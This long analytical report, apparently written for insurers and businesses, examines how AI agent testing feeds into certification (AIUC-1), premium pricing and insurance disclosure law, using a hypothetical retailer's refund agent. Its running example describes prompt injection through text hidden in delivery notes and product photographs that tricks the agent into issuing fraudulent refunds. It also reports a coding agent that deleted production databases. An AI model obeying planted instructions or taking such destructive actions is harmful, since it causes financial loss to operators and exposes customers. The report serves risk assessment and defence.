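| Limits on tools | Approved tools only, with rate limits, transaction caps and logs | The $200 cap and the daily ceiling |
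| Tests of tools | Attempts by outside experts to trigger unauthorised actions, at least every three months | Forbidden refunds and access to other people's orders |
| Personal data | Safeguards against leaks through replies and logs | Home addresses |
| Changes | Formal approval of important changes by a named person | A new model or a new payment tool |
| Failure plans | Named owners, and outside help from lawyers or insurers where needed | The procedure for unauthorised refunds |

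The standard also requires outside testing at least every three months for harmful replies, replies outside the agent's purpose, invented information, and any other serious risks the company has listed. These requirements specify who tests and how often, but they do not set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts, so an insurer has to see the results to know how well the agent performed.

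Some protections that an underwriter might expect are optional under the standard. They include monitoring the agent's output for each type of risk, flagging dangerous replies for human review and giving users a way to intervene. The standard also treats human approval of sensitive tool use as a supplementary control. Two certified refund agents could therefore have quite different safeguards.

The standard's requirement on changes has a gap that could have mattered in July. It requires testing before release only for changes that need formal approval. Its examples of these include a new model, edited instructions, altered safeguards and a 10% shift in evaluation results, but not a new data source, even though AIUC listed data sources as a possible material change in its advice to the Financial Stability Board. A retailer that followed the examples too literally might have let its agent read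 delivery notes without a test, as the retailer here did.

AIUC revises the standard regularly. In early 2026, for instance, it merged the requirement to document change approvals into the one on accountability, and the requirement for transparency reports into the one on transparency policy. An insurer comparing two certificates should check which version each is based on.

### How certification works

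Limebear describes four stages, which usually take four to eight weeks in total:

1. **Gap assessment.** The company and AIUC decide what to certify and identify missing safeguards and documents.
2. **Remediation.** The company fills the gaps.
3. **Technical evaluation.** AIUC attacks the live system, looking for invented answers, prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools.
4. **Audit.** An accredited auditor examines the evidence.

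Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does. AIUC says that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment material. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* supports a narrower role for the auditor. BSI, one of the accredited firms, says that it audits a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the full audit happens once a year. Fin, which sells customer service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate stays valid only if the technical tests are repeated at least every three months. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An underwriter could also ask what kind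 of result would cause a company to lose its certificate.

Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate can decide which product, tools and data it covers. If the retailer certified its agent before adding the tool that pays refunds to a different card, the certificate would provide little information about the agent's most dangerous new ability. AIUC itself warns against treating certification as evidence that a particular system is under control. It proposes a separate assessment of the system as the company uses it, which an insurer could also request.

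### The ElevenLabs policy

The most prominent policy based on AIUC-1 covers voice agents from ElevenLabs. In its announcement, ElevenLabs says that 5,835 tests by AIUC confirmed that the agents were robust. The company's example of an insured risk is an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the policy:

- how many of the 5,835 tests the agents failed, and how serious the failures were
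- which versions and configurations AIUC attacked
- which insurers carry the risk
- the limit, the deductible, the premium and the exclusions

ElevenLabs says customers have deployed more than three million agents on its platform, which is about 500 agents for every test. The missing configurations matter because these agents don't all work in the same way. One company might use its agent to book viewings, while another might let its agent issue refunds.

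It is unclear who holds the policy. ElevenLabs describes itself as the first company to go live with such insurance, but AIUC said in its press release about the policy that insurers can now cover the actions of agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. If the retailer built its agent on this platform, it should ask whether it would be an insured party itself or would have to sue ElevenLabs and hope that the policy paid.

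Customers can also get their own certificate. ElevenLabs says that agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the work done. Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, took four weeks to certify an agent that answers questions about homes, and that configuring the tests took under two hours of engineering time. Certification can therefore take little work for a simple agent on a prepared platform. A refund agent would probably need more, because the retailer's own payment tool, order database and fraud rules would need testing.

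Because of the gaps in the announcement, nobody outside the deal can use it as evidence that 5,835 tests lead to better cover. The gaps do not suggest that the policy is bad, since companies often keep their premiums and policy terms confidential. Kvist said in the announcement that leading insurers were confident in the approach, but it does not name or quote any of them.

### AIUC's conflicting interests

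When Fortune (2025) reported AIUC's launch, the company planned to offer a standard, audits and liability insurance together. Critics object to this combination. Zeltser cites an argument by Zack Korman that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. The jobs are divided like this:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard and accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the auditor | The company seeking a certificate |
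| Attack the system before certification and every quarter | AIUC |
| Audit policies and controls | The chosen auditor |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell the insurance that the certificate makes possible | AIUC |

AIUC benefits in several ways when an applicant passes. A certified company can buy insurance and may recommend the certificate to others, while one that fails may go to a competitor. According to Schellman, another accredited auditor, AIUC's team also helps applicants fix gaps before testing them. This help could make the agents safer, but it also means that a poor test result would reflect badly on AIUC's own advice.

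The auditors do not fully solve the problem, because the applicant chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year. The auditors also appear to see their role differently from one another. Schellman says it only assesses and never acts as a consultant, whereas Sensiba describes applicants working with their auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. ElevenLabs also contributes to the standard's requirements for voice agents, which its own product has to meet.

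Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. AIUC also takes fees from the companies it certifies. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. Rating agencies did not normally lose money when a bond they had rated failed.

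The strength of that reply depends on how much of a loss AIUC would pay itself. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports the company's claim that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses and that established insurers back them. The $15 million it raised would not have been enough to pay a $50 million loss. AIUC does not appear to have published its own share of any payout. It may bear little of the risk and earn mainly commission, as is common for firms that sell cover on behalf of insurers.

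In that case, AIUC would lose much less from a claim than the insurers would. Suppose a firm in this position earns a $20,000 commission on a $100,000 premium, and another $10,000 if claims stay low. A certified agent then causes a $5 million loss. The insurers pay the claim, less the deductible, and the firm does not get the extra $10,000. The bigger threat to the firm is that the insurers might stop working with it, which could end its insurance business. This gives the firm a reason to test properly, but the threat comes later than the fees and depends on the insurers noticing that the tests were weak.

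Insurers have successfully run safety standards before. Trout and colleagues note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Those insurers had to pay claims themselves. An insurer that relies on AIUC-1 could get closer to that position by choosing a sample of certified agents and paying another tester to attack them. It could also ask AIUC to pay a fixed share of every claim. The retailer can ask how much of its own policy's risk AIUC would carry, and get the answer in writing.

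## How test results affect price and limits

An insurer that trusts the retailer's test results still has to turn them into a price. Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The formula is a proposal and does not show how insurers set prices today. Trout and colleagues call it schematic and do not suggest values for its terms. Insurers find losses from AI agents hard to price because they have few past claims to learn from, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (August 2026).

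### What goes into the formula

| Term | What it measures | Proposed source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The cost of one failure | Past incidents, including similar ones without AI, and adversarial tests for the worst cases |
| Probability | How often the system fails for a given amount of use | Performance tests, until insurers have enough claims data |
| Exposure | How much the company uses the system | Ideally a count of requests to the model |
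| System factor | Features that raise or lower the risk | The system's autonomy, human oversight and safeguards |
| Sector factor | How costly errors are in that line of business | The sector, with finance riskier than retail stock control |
| Accumulation factor | The chance that one cause hits many policyholders | Models of possible catastrophes, which the industry has yet to develop fully |
| Profit margin | The share of the premium that the insurer aims to keep | The insurer's own target |

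Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost of claims over the long run. An insurer would calculate it separately for each type of loss and add the results.

Trout and colleagues estimate the probability of a failure from ordinary performance tests, and use adversarial tests to find out how bad it can get, such as the largest payment that somebody can trick the agent into making. This works for honest mistakes but not for refund theft, because performance tests use only honest requests. For theft, the insurer has to take both estimates from adversarial tests, even though test attacks are not a random sample of real ones.

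Both kinds of test have an advantage over claims data because they can measure the agent that the retailer runs now. Claims data comes from last year's systems and averages over companies with very different safeguards.

Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues would rather count requests to the model, much as some vehicle insurers collect driving data, so that light users stop subsidising heavy ones. The Edinburgh Futures Institute also suggests premiums that rise with each request or decision. A count of requests could mislead the refund agent's insurer, because the number of attempted thefts may hardly change when honest Christmas shoppers double the number of conversations.

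The system factor lowers the premium for well-designed systems. Trout and colleagues would charge less for an agent built like CaMeL, which stops planted text from changing the agent's plan, than for one that relies on detecting such text. But the insurer has to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If a filter lowered the attack success rate in tests, the expected loss is already lower, and a further discount would make the premium too low. The factor should give discounts only for safeguards the tests did not measure, such as having an employee on call at night who can switch the agent off.

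### A worked premium

Suppose people try to cheat the refund agent 2,400 times a year, which is 0.1% of its conversations. If 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $200, the expected loss from theft is $9,600 a year. The insurer also assumes a 1% chance each year that the restriction on order records fails and many customers' data leaks. Such a leak would cost $1.5 million, so it adds $15,000 to the expected yearly loss.

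1. The total expected loss is $24,600.
2. The insurer multiplies this by 0.9 for safeguards, 1.1 for the sector and 1.2 for accumulation, which gives about $29,225.
3. It divides the result by 0.7 to leave a 30% margin, which gives a premium of about $41,750.

The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the 30% would also have to cover the broker's commission and claims staff. With these factors, each extra dollar of expected loss adds about $1.70 to the premium.

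| Change | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24,600 | $41,750 |
| The attack success rate doubles to 4% | $34,200 | $58,000 |
| The yearly chance of a leak rises to 3% | $54,600 | $92,700 |
| A leak costs $500,000 instead of $1.5 million | $14,600 | $24,800 |

The chance of a leak affects the premium more than the attack success rate does, but monthly tests measure it much less well. A 1% yearly chance of a leak, at 2,400 attempts a year, means about one leak in 240,000 attempts. Even if the testers aimed all 1,200 attempts in every round at the order records and never succeeded, they would need 50 years to show with 95% confidence that leaks were that rare.

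The underwriter must therefore estimate the chance of a leak from other evidence, such as data breaches at similar companies and a review of the agent's permissions. Adversarial tests are more useful for learning what a leak could contain. Suppose the testers show that the agent's database holds ten years of orders, and the retailer removes the old ones so that the worst leak would cost $500,000. The premium would fall by about $17,000, slightly more than if the retailer stopped every theft.

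### Munich Re's aiSure

The clearest existing link between measured performance and payment is aiSure, a group of policies from the reinsurer Munich Re, which first insured an AI model in 2018. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper, and Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. Munich Re reviews how the company built the model and how it monitors and updates it, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data.
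2. It uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. Prosiegel, in *Insuring AI*, a presentation for actuaries, adds stress tests and variation over time and between subsets of the data.
3. The two sides agree on a measure and a threshold. A company that sells a fraud detector might promise that it will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions.
4. Munich Re sets the premium according to the model's quality and stability.
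5. If performance falls below the threshold and somebody suffers a loss as a result, Munich Re pays.

The threshold can also be human performance. In an example from Munich Re's *aiSelf*, a bank replaces its property valuers with its own AI model. Munich Re pays if the model makes a costly mistake that a human valuer would not have made.

The retailer might use such a policy to insure a promise that the agent will get the amount wrong in no more than 1% of its 20,000 monthly refunds. If the agent's true error rate is 0.8%, chance would push the monthly rate above 1% in less than one month in 1,000. If the true rate is 0.95%, this would happen in about 22% of months. A small difference in measured performance could therefore change the price substantially.

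These figures assume that errors are independent. Munich Re's *aiSure™* warns that an AI system keeps making the same mistake until someone finds and corrects it, so a faulty update could push the error rate far above 1%. The same page describes the product as suited to frequent, small losses that add up, which fits wrong refunds better than a single large data leak.

The retailer would also need to check how much the policy pays when the agent's errors exceed the threshold. Prosiegel describes insurance for errors above expectation, while the white paper describes cover for the damage incurred. If 300 refunds were wrong in a month and each cost the retailer $60, the retailer might receive $6,000 for the 100 errors above the threshold or $18,000 for all 300.

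### How the method estimates failure

Munich Re says it can automatically price the risk that a model underperforms, and refers readers to two research papers. One of them, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), studies models that predict numbers, such as house prices. It applies conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on known cases to set limits on its errors in new ones.

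In the simplest version, the insurer estimates the failure rate by counting the test cases with an unacceptably large error, adding one, and dividing by the total number of cases plus one. If 19 of 999 valuations are wrong by more than $20,000, the estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%. Adding one makes the estimate cautious, so on average it will be at least as high as the true failure rate, provided that the new cases resemble the test cases.

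Singh and colleagues also simulated what happens when the inputs change after testing. As the change grew, the basic method began to understate the risk. A corrected version, which gave more weight to test cases that resembled the new inputs, did not understate the risk on average, but its estimates varied widely when the change was large. The researchers assumed they knew exactly how the inputs had changed and left arbitrary changes to future work.

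*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares a version of the same technique with ways of correcting a model's own confidence scores. The researchers tested models that sort inputs into categories, using five image collections. No method was the most accurate for every model and collection. One of the more accurate methods usually understated the risk, which could lead an insurer to charge too little. The researchers note that most practical problems involve data that change over time, and that their method still needs extending to handle this.

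### Whether the method works for deliberate attacks

A fraudster chooses inputs that make the agent fail. Suppose the insurer prices theft at the 2% success rate from the tests, and then somebody publishes a trick like the August delivery note, which worked in 35% of repeats. If all 2,400 attempts in a year used it, thefts would cost $168,000 instead of $9,600, even if the 2% rate was correct for the attacks the testers tried.

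The corrected method cannot solve this problem. It can give more weight to a kind of input that was rare in the test, but it has no results for a kind that never appeared. It also requires the insurer to know how the inputs have changed, which is difficult because fraudsters keep their plans secret.

Munich Re's white paper suggests a way to price the risk of some attacks. To estimate how often a model will leak private data, an insurer can simulate many attacks, including prompt injections, and measure how many succeed. But the paper limits the result to "the given privacy attacks", so the estimate may not hold for new ones. In *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, Computer Weekly asked the head of the company's AI insurance team about risks including prompt injections. He discussed hallucinations, copyright and discrimination, but not prompt injections.

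Insurers can cover attacks that they cannot price precisely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that several products expressly cover evasion (designing an input to fool a model) and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). A policy limit makes this possible because the insurer knows the most it can lose, even if its estimate of the probability is badly wrong.

Munich Re's approach looks well suited to the refund agent's honest mistakes. It could also provide a starting price for covering theft by known tricks, but the insurer would have to retest often and protect itself through the policy's other terms.

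### Limits, deductibles, exclusions and conditions

Test results can change what a policy covers as well as its price. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the insurer learns | How it might respond |
|---|---|
| Small thefts are common, but the payment tool caps each one | Raise the deductible, so that the retailer pays for small thefts itself |
| A tester obtained another customer's records, and the repair is unfinished | Set a low limit for data leaks until a retest succeeds |
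| The agent still obeys instructions hidden in photographs | Exclude losses from this type of attack until the retailer fixes it |
| The retailer relies on staff to catch suspicious refunds | Require that staff keep checking them, as a condition of cover |

According to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, insurers that add generative AI to existing policies typically attach conditions or a sub-limit, which is a lower limit for one type of loss. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a legal commentary, predicts that companies that cannot show good control of autonomous AI will face restricted cover, exclusions or much higher premiums.

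Two policies with nearly the same price can offer very different protection. In the worked example, a $25,000 deductible on each claim would lower the premium from $41,750 to about $25,000, and the retailer would pay for the thefts and the first $25,000 of a leak. With no deductible but a $500,000 limit on leaks, the premium would be about $24,800, and a leak could leave the retailer with $1 million to pay.

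The deductible is the better choice for most retailers that can afford small losses. It saves about $16,700 in premium and adds an average of $9,850 a year in losses.

When a policy has a deductible, it also matters what counts as one claim. In August, the retailer found 41 thefts of $180 each. With a $1,000 deductible per claim, it would receive nothing if each theft were a separate claim, but $6,380 if all 41 formed one claim. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies state when AI losses count as one event. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks counted as one event or two.

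Terms can also change during the policy. Under the approach in Munich Re's white paper, if a company builds its product on somebody else's model, the insurer can pause the cover or change the threshold or price when the underlying model gets worse. A pause would protect the insurer but could leave the retailer without cover just when a provider's update makes the agent riskier. The retailer should ask who decides that the model has got worse, what evidence they need and how much notice they must give.

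Trout and colleagues suggest giving policyholders time to fix the faults that an audit finds. A company that fixed them would keep its terms, and one that didn't would face a different premium or lose its cover at renewal. This would encourage the retailer to repair a weakness quickly, but also to prefer lenient testers, so the insurer would need a say in who does the testing.

### Discounts for good controls

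Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, citing a 2023 article by J. E. Gudgel on risk management at US nuclear power plants. They also say that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups, citing two academic papers from 2019 and a web page by the cyber insurer Coalition about premium credits for customers who use a security monitoring service.

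These sources vary in value. One of the 2019 papers is directly relevant because it examined how insurers price cyber policies, but its lead author, Sasha Romanosky, also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The Coalition page promotes Coalition's own offer. Both percentages are maximums, and Trout and colleagues do not give an average discount or the share of policyholders who get one.

The discounts also don't show that an insurer would reward a low attack success rate. It is much easier for an underwriter to check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication than to judge whether 1,200 attacks were demanding. Nuclear safety reports are a closer parallel because they require technical judgement, but a reactor changes far more slowly than a refund agent.

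Even a generous discount would not pay for the retailer's monthly tests. A 25% discount on the $41,750 premium would save about $10,400 a year, while twelve rounds at $5,000 each would cost $60,000. A 40% discount would save $16,700, which is still less than the $20,000 cost of quarterly rounds. To recover the rest, the retailer would need to have fewer thefts, or the insurer would need to offer a higher limit or drop an exclusion because of the results.

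Trout and colleagues would eventually like insurers to have a standard score for AI agents. They compare it to the Insurance Services Office's ratings of local fire protection in the US, which run from 0 to 105.5 and take into account equipment, training and water supply. Property insurers charge less in communities with better ratings. A score for an agent would need to expire much sooner, because a single update to the agent could immediately make the score wrong.

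### Losses from a shared model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1.5 million leak. If the leaks have unrelated causes, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the risk comes from one fault in a model that every retailer uses, each year has a 99% chance of no leaks and a 1% chance of 1,000 leaks, which would cost $1.5 billion.

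The average cost is $15 million a year in both cases, and each retailer's own test results could look the same. But the insurer would collect only about $42 million a year in premiums, which is more than enough to pay for ten leaks but less than 3% of the cost of 1,000. The insurer cannot learn which situation it is in by testing each agent separately.

Good tests can reduce the danger but not remove it. If every retailer restricted its agent's access to order records, a fault in the shared model would expose less data at each one. If one retailer's testers found a weakness, the insurer could warn the other 999. But if an attack that no tester had thought of worked on the shared model, all 1,000 retailers could have clean reports and still suffer losses in the same week.

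The accumulation factor of 1.2 in the worked example adds about $7,000 to each premium, or $7 million a year across the 1,000 retailers. At that rate, the insurer would need more than 200 years to collect $1.5 billion. It would have to buy reinsurance, limit how many customers using the same model it accepts, or exclude the shared risk.

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect it to grow quickly. CSIS is more pessimistic. It says no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of a failure in a shared model, and it compares the problem to insuring against terrorism or a pandemic.

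For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, such as outages and widespread defects. This would protect the insurer from a ruinous year, but the retailer could lose cover for a leak it had no way to prevent. The exclusion would also be hard to apply. If the agent revealed a stranger's address, the cause might be a fault in the model, a badly written instruction or both, and the insurer and the retailer might not be able to tell which without detailed logs.

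## What test records do to disclosure duties and claims

The test records that help an insurer set the retailer's premium can later affect whether the insurer pays a claim. Suppose the retailer's policy renews every April, and in March a tester hides text in a photograph of a damaged kettle. The text makes the refund agent record the parcel as lost, and the payment tool then issues the refund.

| Date | What happens | What the retailer knows | What it has to tell the insurer or do |
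|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The attack works in 8 of 20 repeats. Staff start checking by hand any refund that involves a photograph. | The testers and the security manager know about the weakness. | Repair it, and report it if the current policy requires that |
| 20 March | The finance director signs the renewal application. | The director has not read the test report. | Describe the risk accurately |
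| 1 April | The policy renews. It requires the retailer to repair severe weaknesses within 45 days of finding them. | The repair is unfinished. | Finish by 24 April |
| 24 April | The deadline passes. | The engineers know they are late. | Tell the insurer, if the policy requires it |
| 12–14 May | Fraudsters use the trick to steal $90,000. Staff approve the refunds because they cannot see the hidden text. | The fraud analyst finds the thefts on 14 May. | Give prompt notice of the loss |
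| 20 May | The repair goes live. | The original attack no longer works. | Keep the evidence |

Whether the insurer has to pay depends on the policy's wording and which country's or state's law applies. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided an insurance dispute that depended on AI test evidence. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis from that month by the law firm Stewarts, says it is not yet clear how traditional policies will apply to losses caused by AI. The closest precedents come from cyber insurance and are only analogies.

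### What the retailer has to disclose at renewal

Under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it takes out a policy. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a careful insurer to ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence such an insurer's decision whether to offer cover and on what terms. An attack that steals refunds in 8 of 20 tries would almost certainly be material, but a single rude reply probably would not.

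The retailer could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the finance director about the March test. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a company is treated as knowing what is known to its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance. It also ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed, including information held by an outside testing firm. People who suspect a problem and deliberately avoid confirming it count as knowing about it. The director should therefore ask the security manager for a list of open findings before signing, and keep the reply.

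The presentation to the insurer has to be reasonably clear and accessible, so sending all 1,200 test conversations would not be enough. A short paragraph giving the attack's success rate, the temporary safeguard and the expected repair date would be more useful. If the director learns of the weakness after signing the application, the retailer can still correct it until the new contract begins.

US law varies by state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties* lets an insurer void a policy over a false statement only if the statement appears in the policy or the written application. The applicant must also have meant to deceive the insurer, or the statement must have materially affected the risk, so an insurer can void a policy over an honest mistake if it was material.

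The exact wording of the question matters under a rule like this. If the application asks whether the retailer tests its agent for prompt injection, "yes" is true, even though it reveals nothing about the kettle. If it asks for all unrepaired severe findings, "none" is false. California goes further and lets an insurer rescind a policy, or cancel it from the start, when the applicant has withheld a material fact.

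### What happens if the application was wrong

A UK insurer has a remedy only if it can show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms had it received a fair presentation. If it also proves that the retailer acted deliberately or recklessly, it can refuse all claims and keep the premium. For other breaches, the Act's schedule *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches* bases the remedy on what the insurer would have done:

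| With a fair presentation, the insurer would have... | What it can do after an honest or careless breach |
|---|---|
| Refused to offer cover | Refuse all claims, but return the premium |
| Added a term, such as an exclusion for planted instructions | Treat the policy as if it had always contained that term |
| Charged more | Reduce the claim in proportion |

The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* confirm that these remedies also apply to renewals.

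Suppose the insurer charged $41,750 but would have charged $58,000 if it had known about the weakness. It has to pay 41,750/58,000 of the claim, or about 72%. If it would otherwise have owed $90,000 for the May thefts, it now owes about $64,800.

Airmic, a UK association for risk managers, offers its members a sample clause that lets the policyholder pay the missing premium instead. The retailer would pay another $16,250 and avoid a cut of about $25,200. The clause saves the policyholder money whenever the claim is larger than the premium the insurer should have charged.

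The Illinois statute has no such sliding scale. Hinshaw's *Misrepresentation in Renewal Application Voids Professional Liability Policy* describes a two-partner Illinois law firm where one partner applied to renew the firm's insurance less than three months after a client confronted him about a dismissed lawsuit. When the other partner learned of the problem, he told the insurer immediately. The insurer still won the right to rescind the whole policy, so the innocent partner lost his cover too. At the retailer, one manager's false answer could likewise end everyone else's cover, including for losses that have nothing to do with photographs.

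### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, lost its cyber insurance in a similar way in 2022. In March, it told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The policy began on 4 April, and ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May.

According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers said its investigation found that ICS used multifactor authentication (MFA) only for its firewall, not for the server. The chief executive and a person responsible for network security had signed the application. ICS had disclosed an earlier ransomware attack to Travelers and said it had since improved its security. Travelers argued that the statements about MFA had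 materially affected the risk, which is the test in the Illinois statute.

The court never ruled on that argument. In August, Insurance Journal reported, the two sides agreed to ask the court to declare the policy void from the start, leaving ICS without cover for any past, present or future claim. Each side paid its own legal costs. The case shows that an insurer may try to void a policy this way and that a policyholder may agree to it, but not how a judge would have ruled.

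The retailer could make a similar mistake by saying that it filters prompt injections when the filter reads chat messages but not photographs. The analogy is weaker for claims about how well the agent resists attack, because resistance is a matter of degree, while an investigator can check whether a server requires a second proof of identity. An insurer would find exact test counts and a list of open findings much harder to dispute than the statement "our agent resists manipulation."

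### When the retailer breaks a promise

Whether or not the renewal application was accurate, the retailer missed its 24 April deadline. The consequences depend on the kind of promise the policy contains.

Under UK law, a warranty is a promise that the policyholder must keep exactly. Breaking one used to end the insurer's liability for good. The official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* explain that a breach now only suspends cover until the policyholder remedies it, and that meeting a missed deadline late counts as a remedy. If the 45-day term is a warranty, the retailer has no cover from 24 April to 20 May, so the insurer would not have to pay for the May thefts, but it could have to pay for a theft on 25 May. If the fraudsters also obtained addresses on 13 May and the victims sued in July, the retailer would still have no cover for those lawsuits, because the leak happened during the suspension.

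The Act has an exception for promises that are irrelevant to the loss. The notes give the example of a flood that damages a building whose windows have the wrong locks. The insurer should pay, because the right locks could not have reduced the risk of that flood. If the refund agent had invented a returns policy in May, the retailer could similarly argue that the unfinished photograph repair made no difference to the loss.

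The exception would probably not help with the thefts. The retailer has to show that its delay *could not* have increased the risk of the loss, and the insurer does not have to prove that the delay caused the loss. If the fraudsters used different hidden text from the tester's, the retailer could run the fraudsters' photographs against the repaired agent. If the photographs work as often as before, this would suggest that an earlier repair would not have prevented the thefts. But it would be hard to prove from such tests that the delay could not have increased the risk, because the agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next.

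Business policies can also remove most of these protections if the wording is clear enough, so the retailer should try to negotiate the deadline before signing. It should take the same care with terms that require it to maintain a safeguard. A promise to keep the $200 cap switched on is easier to keep and to prove than a promise that staff will review "all" suspicious refunds, since they could easily miss one on a busy evening.

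### The City of Hamilton's refused claim

An insurer denied a claim from the Canadian city of Hamilton because the city had not finished installing multi-factor authentication. Ransomware had disabled about 80% of the city's network in February 2024. Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025) reports that the city's policy excluded losses if the lack of multi-factor authentication was the root cause. The insurer had asked for this safeguard in late 2022. A councillor complained that the city knew in 2023 that it was not complying, but that staff had not told the council.

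Hamilton hired outside lawyers to review the refusal. They agreed that the city had not followed the policy's terms, so it did not sue, according to the Hamilton Independent. The local broadcaster CHCH puts the refused claim at 5 million Canadian dollars. If that is right, insurance would have paid only about 27% of the 18.3 million the city had spent by July 2025.

Hamilton's exclusion applied only if the missing safeguard was the root cause of the loss. If the retailer's policy had a similar exclusion, investigators would have to establish why the agent paid the fraudsters, and the test record would be central evidence. The March report shows that hidden text could cause such payments, and the stored photographs would show whether it did in May.

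### Known circumstances and prompt notice

Many liability policies exclude losses from circumstances the policyholder knew about before the policy began. Such an exclusion could apply even if the retailer had told the insurer everything about the kettle. Before renewing, the retailer should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that it will cover losses from the listed weaknesses, or to say when cover for each will begin.

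Disclosure may be worthwhile even if the insurer insists on an exclusion. The retailer would lose cover for the $90,000 theft but keep it for an unrelated data leak that might cost $1.5 million. If it hid the weakness, it could lose cover for both.

Some liability policies also let a company notify its insurer of a problem before the policy expires, so that later claims arising from it fall under the old policy. The retailer could try this in March, in case customers sue over leaked addresses. But the insurer might reply that a weakness found on a test copy, with no victim, is too remote from any claim. The retailer's theft cover may follow different rules, for example by depending on when the retailer discovered the loss.

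The retailer must usually notify the insurer promptly after a loss. The analyst found the thefts on 14 May, but if monitoring had sent an alert on 12 May that nobody read, the insurer might argue that the retailer should have reported them two days earlier. The person who handles insurance may not learn that money is missing until a week after the security team does, so the incident procedure should name someone to contact the insurer.

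The penalty for late notice varies. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that under UK law an insurer can decline a claim if the policyholder breaches a "condition precedent", a requirement the policyholder must meet before the insurer has to pay. If the policyholder breaches an ordinary condition, the insurer can only claim damages, which are of little use because the breach rarely causes the insurer a significant loss. Calling every term a condition precedent does not necessarily make it one. In many US states, the insurer must show that the delay harmed it. Courts are often stricter about late notice under policies that cover only claims reported before the policy ends.

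### How records can help the retailer

Without records, the retailer would have to ask the insurer to take its word for what happened. The following records would help most in the May claim:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Dated test reports, with the number and type of attempts | When the weakness appeared, and how hard the retailer had looked for it |
| Repair tickets with owners and deadlines | Whether staff were working on the repair or ignoring it |
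| The model's dated version, configuration codes and the provider's notices | Whether the provider changed something |
| Past versions of the instructions, tools and permissions, with their hashes | Whether the retailer changed something |
| Conversations, uploaded photographs and tool calls | Whether an outsider caused the payments |
| Alerts, and when staff opened them | When the retailer discovered the thefts |

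Suppose that in February the retailer had tried 60 attacks using text hidden in photographs, and none had worked. If the March attacks were similar, the success of 8 out of 20 would be strong evidence that something had changed in between. The retailer could then search the change history for February and early March instead of arguing about whether the fault had existed for years.

The next dispute may be over who made the change. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a likely argument in which a business blames the developer of its AI system, and the developer replies that the business configured it badly or gave it too much access. The retailer can again compare the old and new model versions, keeping everything else the same. If the attack works once in 100 attempts on the old version and 40 times in 100 on the new one, the provider's update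 probably made the difference. If it works equally often on both, the retailer should look at its own changes. If it works only when the new model and the new instructions are combined, each side has a reasonable case against the other.

Even with this evidence, the provider may not have to pay, because its contract may limit what it owes. The provider can also point out that the retailer knew about the weakness by 10 March and kept the agent running.

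Logs can also affect which policy pays. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in nine seconds. The agent had valid credentials, and nobody had attacked the company. Cyber policies often assume an intruder, so the magazine warns that they may not cover such a loss. The retailer's agent also used its own credentials, but the photographs would show that outsiders had manipulated it. That would support a claim under a policy covering fraud or attacks, although the insurer might still argue that nobody had broken into a computer.

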